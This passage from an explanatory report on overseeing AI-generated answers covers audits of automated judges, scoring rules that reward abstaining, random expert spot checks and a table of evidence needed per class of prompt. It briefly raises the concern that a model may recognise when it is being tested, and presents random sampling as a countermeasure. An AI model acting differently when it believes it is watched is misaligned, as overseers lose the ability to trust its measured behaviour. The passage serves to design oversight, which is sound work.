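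One argument is that approval means nothing if the reviewer doesn't understand what they are approving. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they expect AI to produce more than reviewers can check well before its output becomes too difficult for experts. Checking only a sample reduces the work, and people may also check more carefully if they know they could be audited.

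In such an audit, the builders of a system that answers and grades prompts would explain why its judge accepted a particular answer and what would have made it reject that answer. This could reveal that nobody understands the rubric any more, but it wouldn't show that the answer was right. The audits are only a proposal, so their effect on errors is still a prediction.

### Declining to answer, and checking at random

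A system can decline to answer some prompts, as prover-estimator debate already does when an argument is too unstable. A builder can also teach a generator to abstain, using prompts with known answers. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A higher penalty for wrong answers makes the system abstain more often. Abstaining can raise accuracy while making the system less useful, so the builder should report the share of prompts answered next to the accuracy.

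Random expert checks are the most practical way to address the concern that a model may recognise a test. The builder lets the system answer real prompts, then draws a random sample for an expert to check. The generator can't recognise which prompts will be checked, because nobody has chosen them when it answers.

The sample can be small. In the earlier example, an expert who checked 50 accepted answers would expect to find about 3 wrong ones before training and 15 after it, even though the approval rate rose. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, the expert must check 59 and find no errors.

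A small sample will usually miss a rare disaster. The method also works only if an expert could judge the answer, given enough time. It therefore suits the curator's prompt, where a specialist can spend a day in the library checking a few lists, but it doesn't help with questions that no expert can settle.

How much evidence to ask for depends on the class of prompt and how serious a mistake would be. The table gives the minimum for each class.

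| Class of prompt | Evidence required before relying on an answer | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A program can test the answer | A passed test that the generator couldn't alter, and a person's confirmation that it tests the right thing | Treat the answer as a draft |
| Events will settle it | A good score on many earlier forecasts of the same kind, all about events after the model's training data ends | Don't base a decision on the stated probability |
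| It splits into checkable parts | A source for every claim that matters, and random expert checks that also look for omissions | Use only the parts with a confirmed source |
| A flaw would be plain once somebody pointed it out | A critic with a measured catch rate on both planted and genuine errors, plus an expert's review if one missed flaw would be costly | Have an expert review the whole answer |
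| It turns on taste or values | Evidence that the judge predicts the reactions of the people concerned | Offer several answers and let those people choose |
| None of these | No known test is sufficient | Present the answer as an opinion, with the arguments on each side, or abstain |
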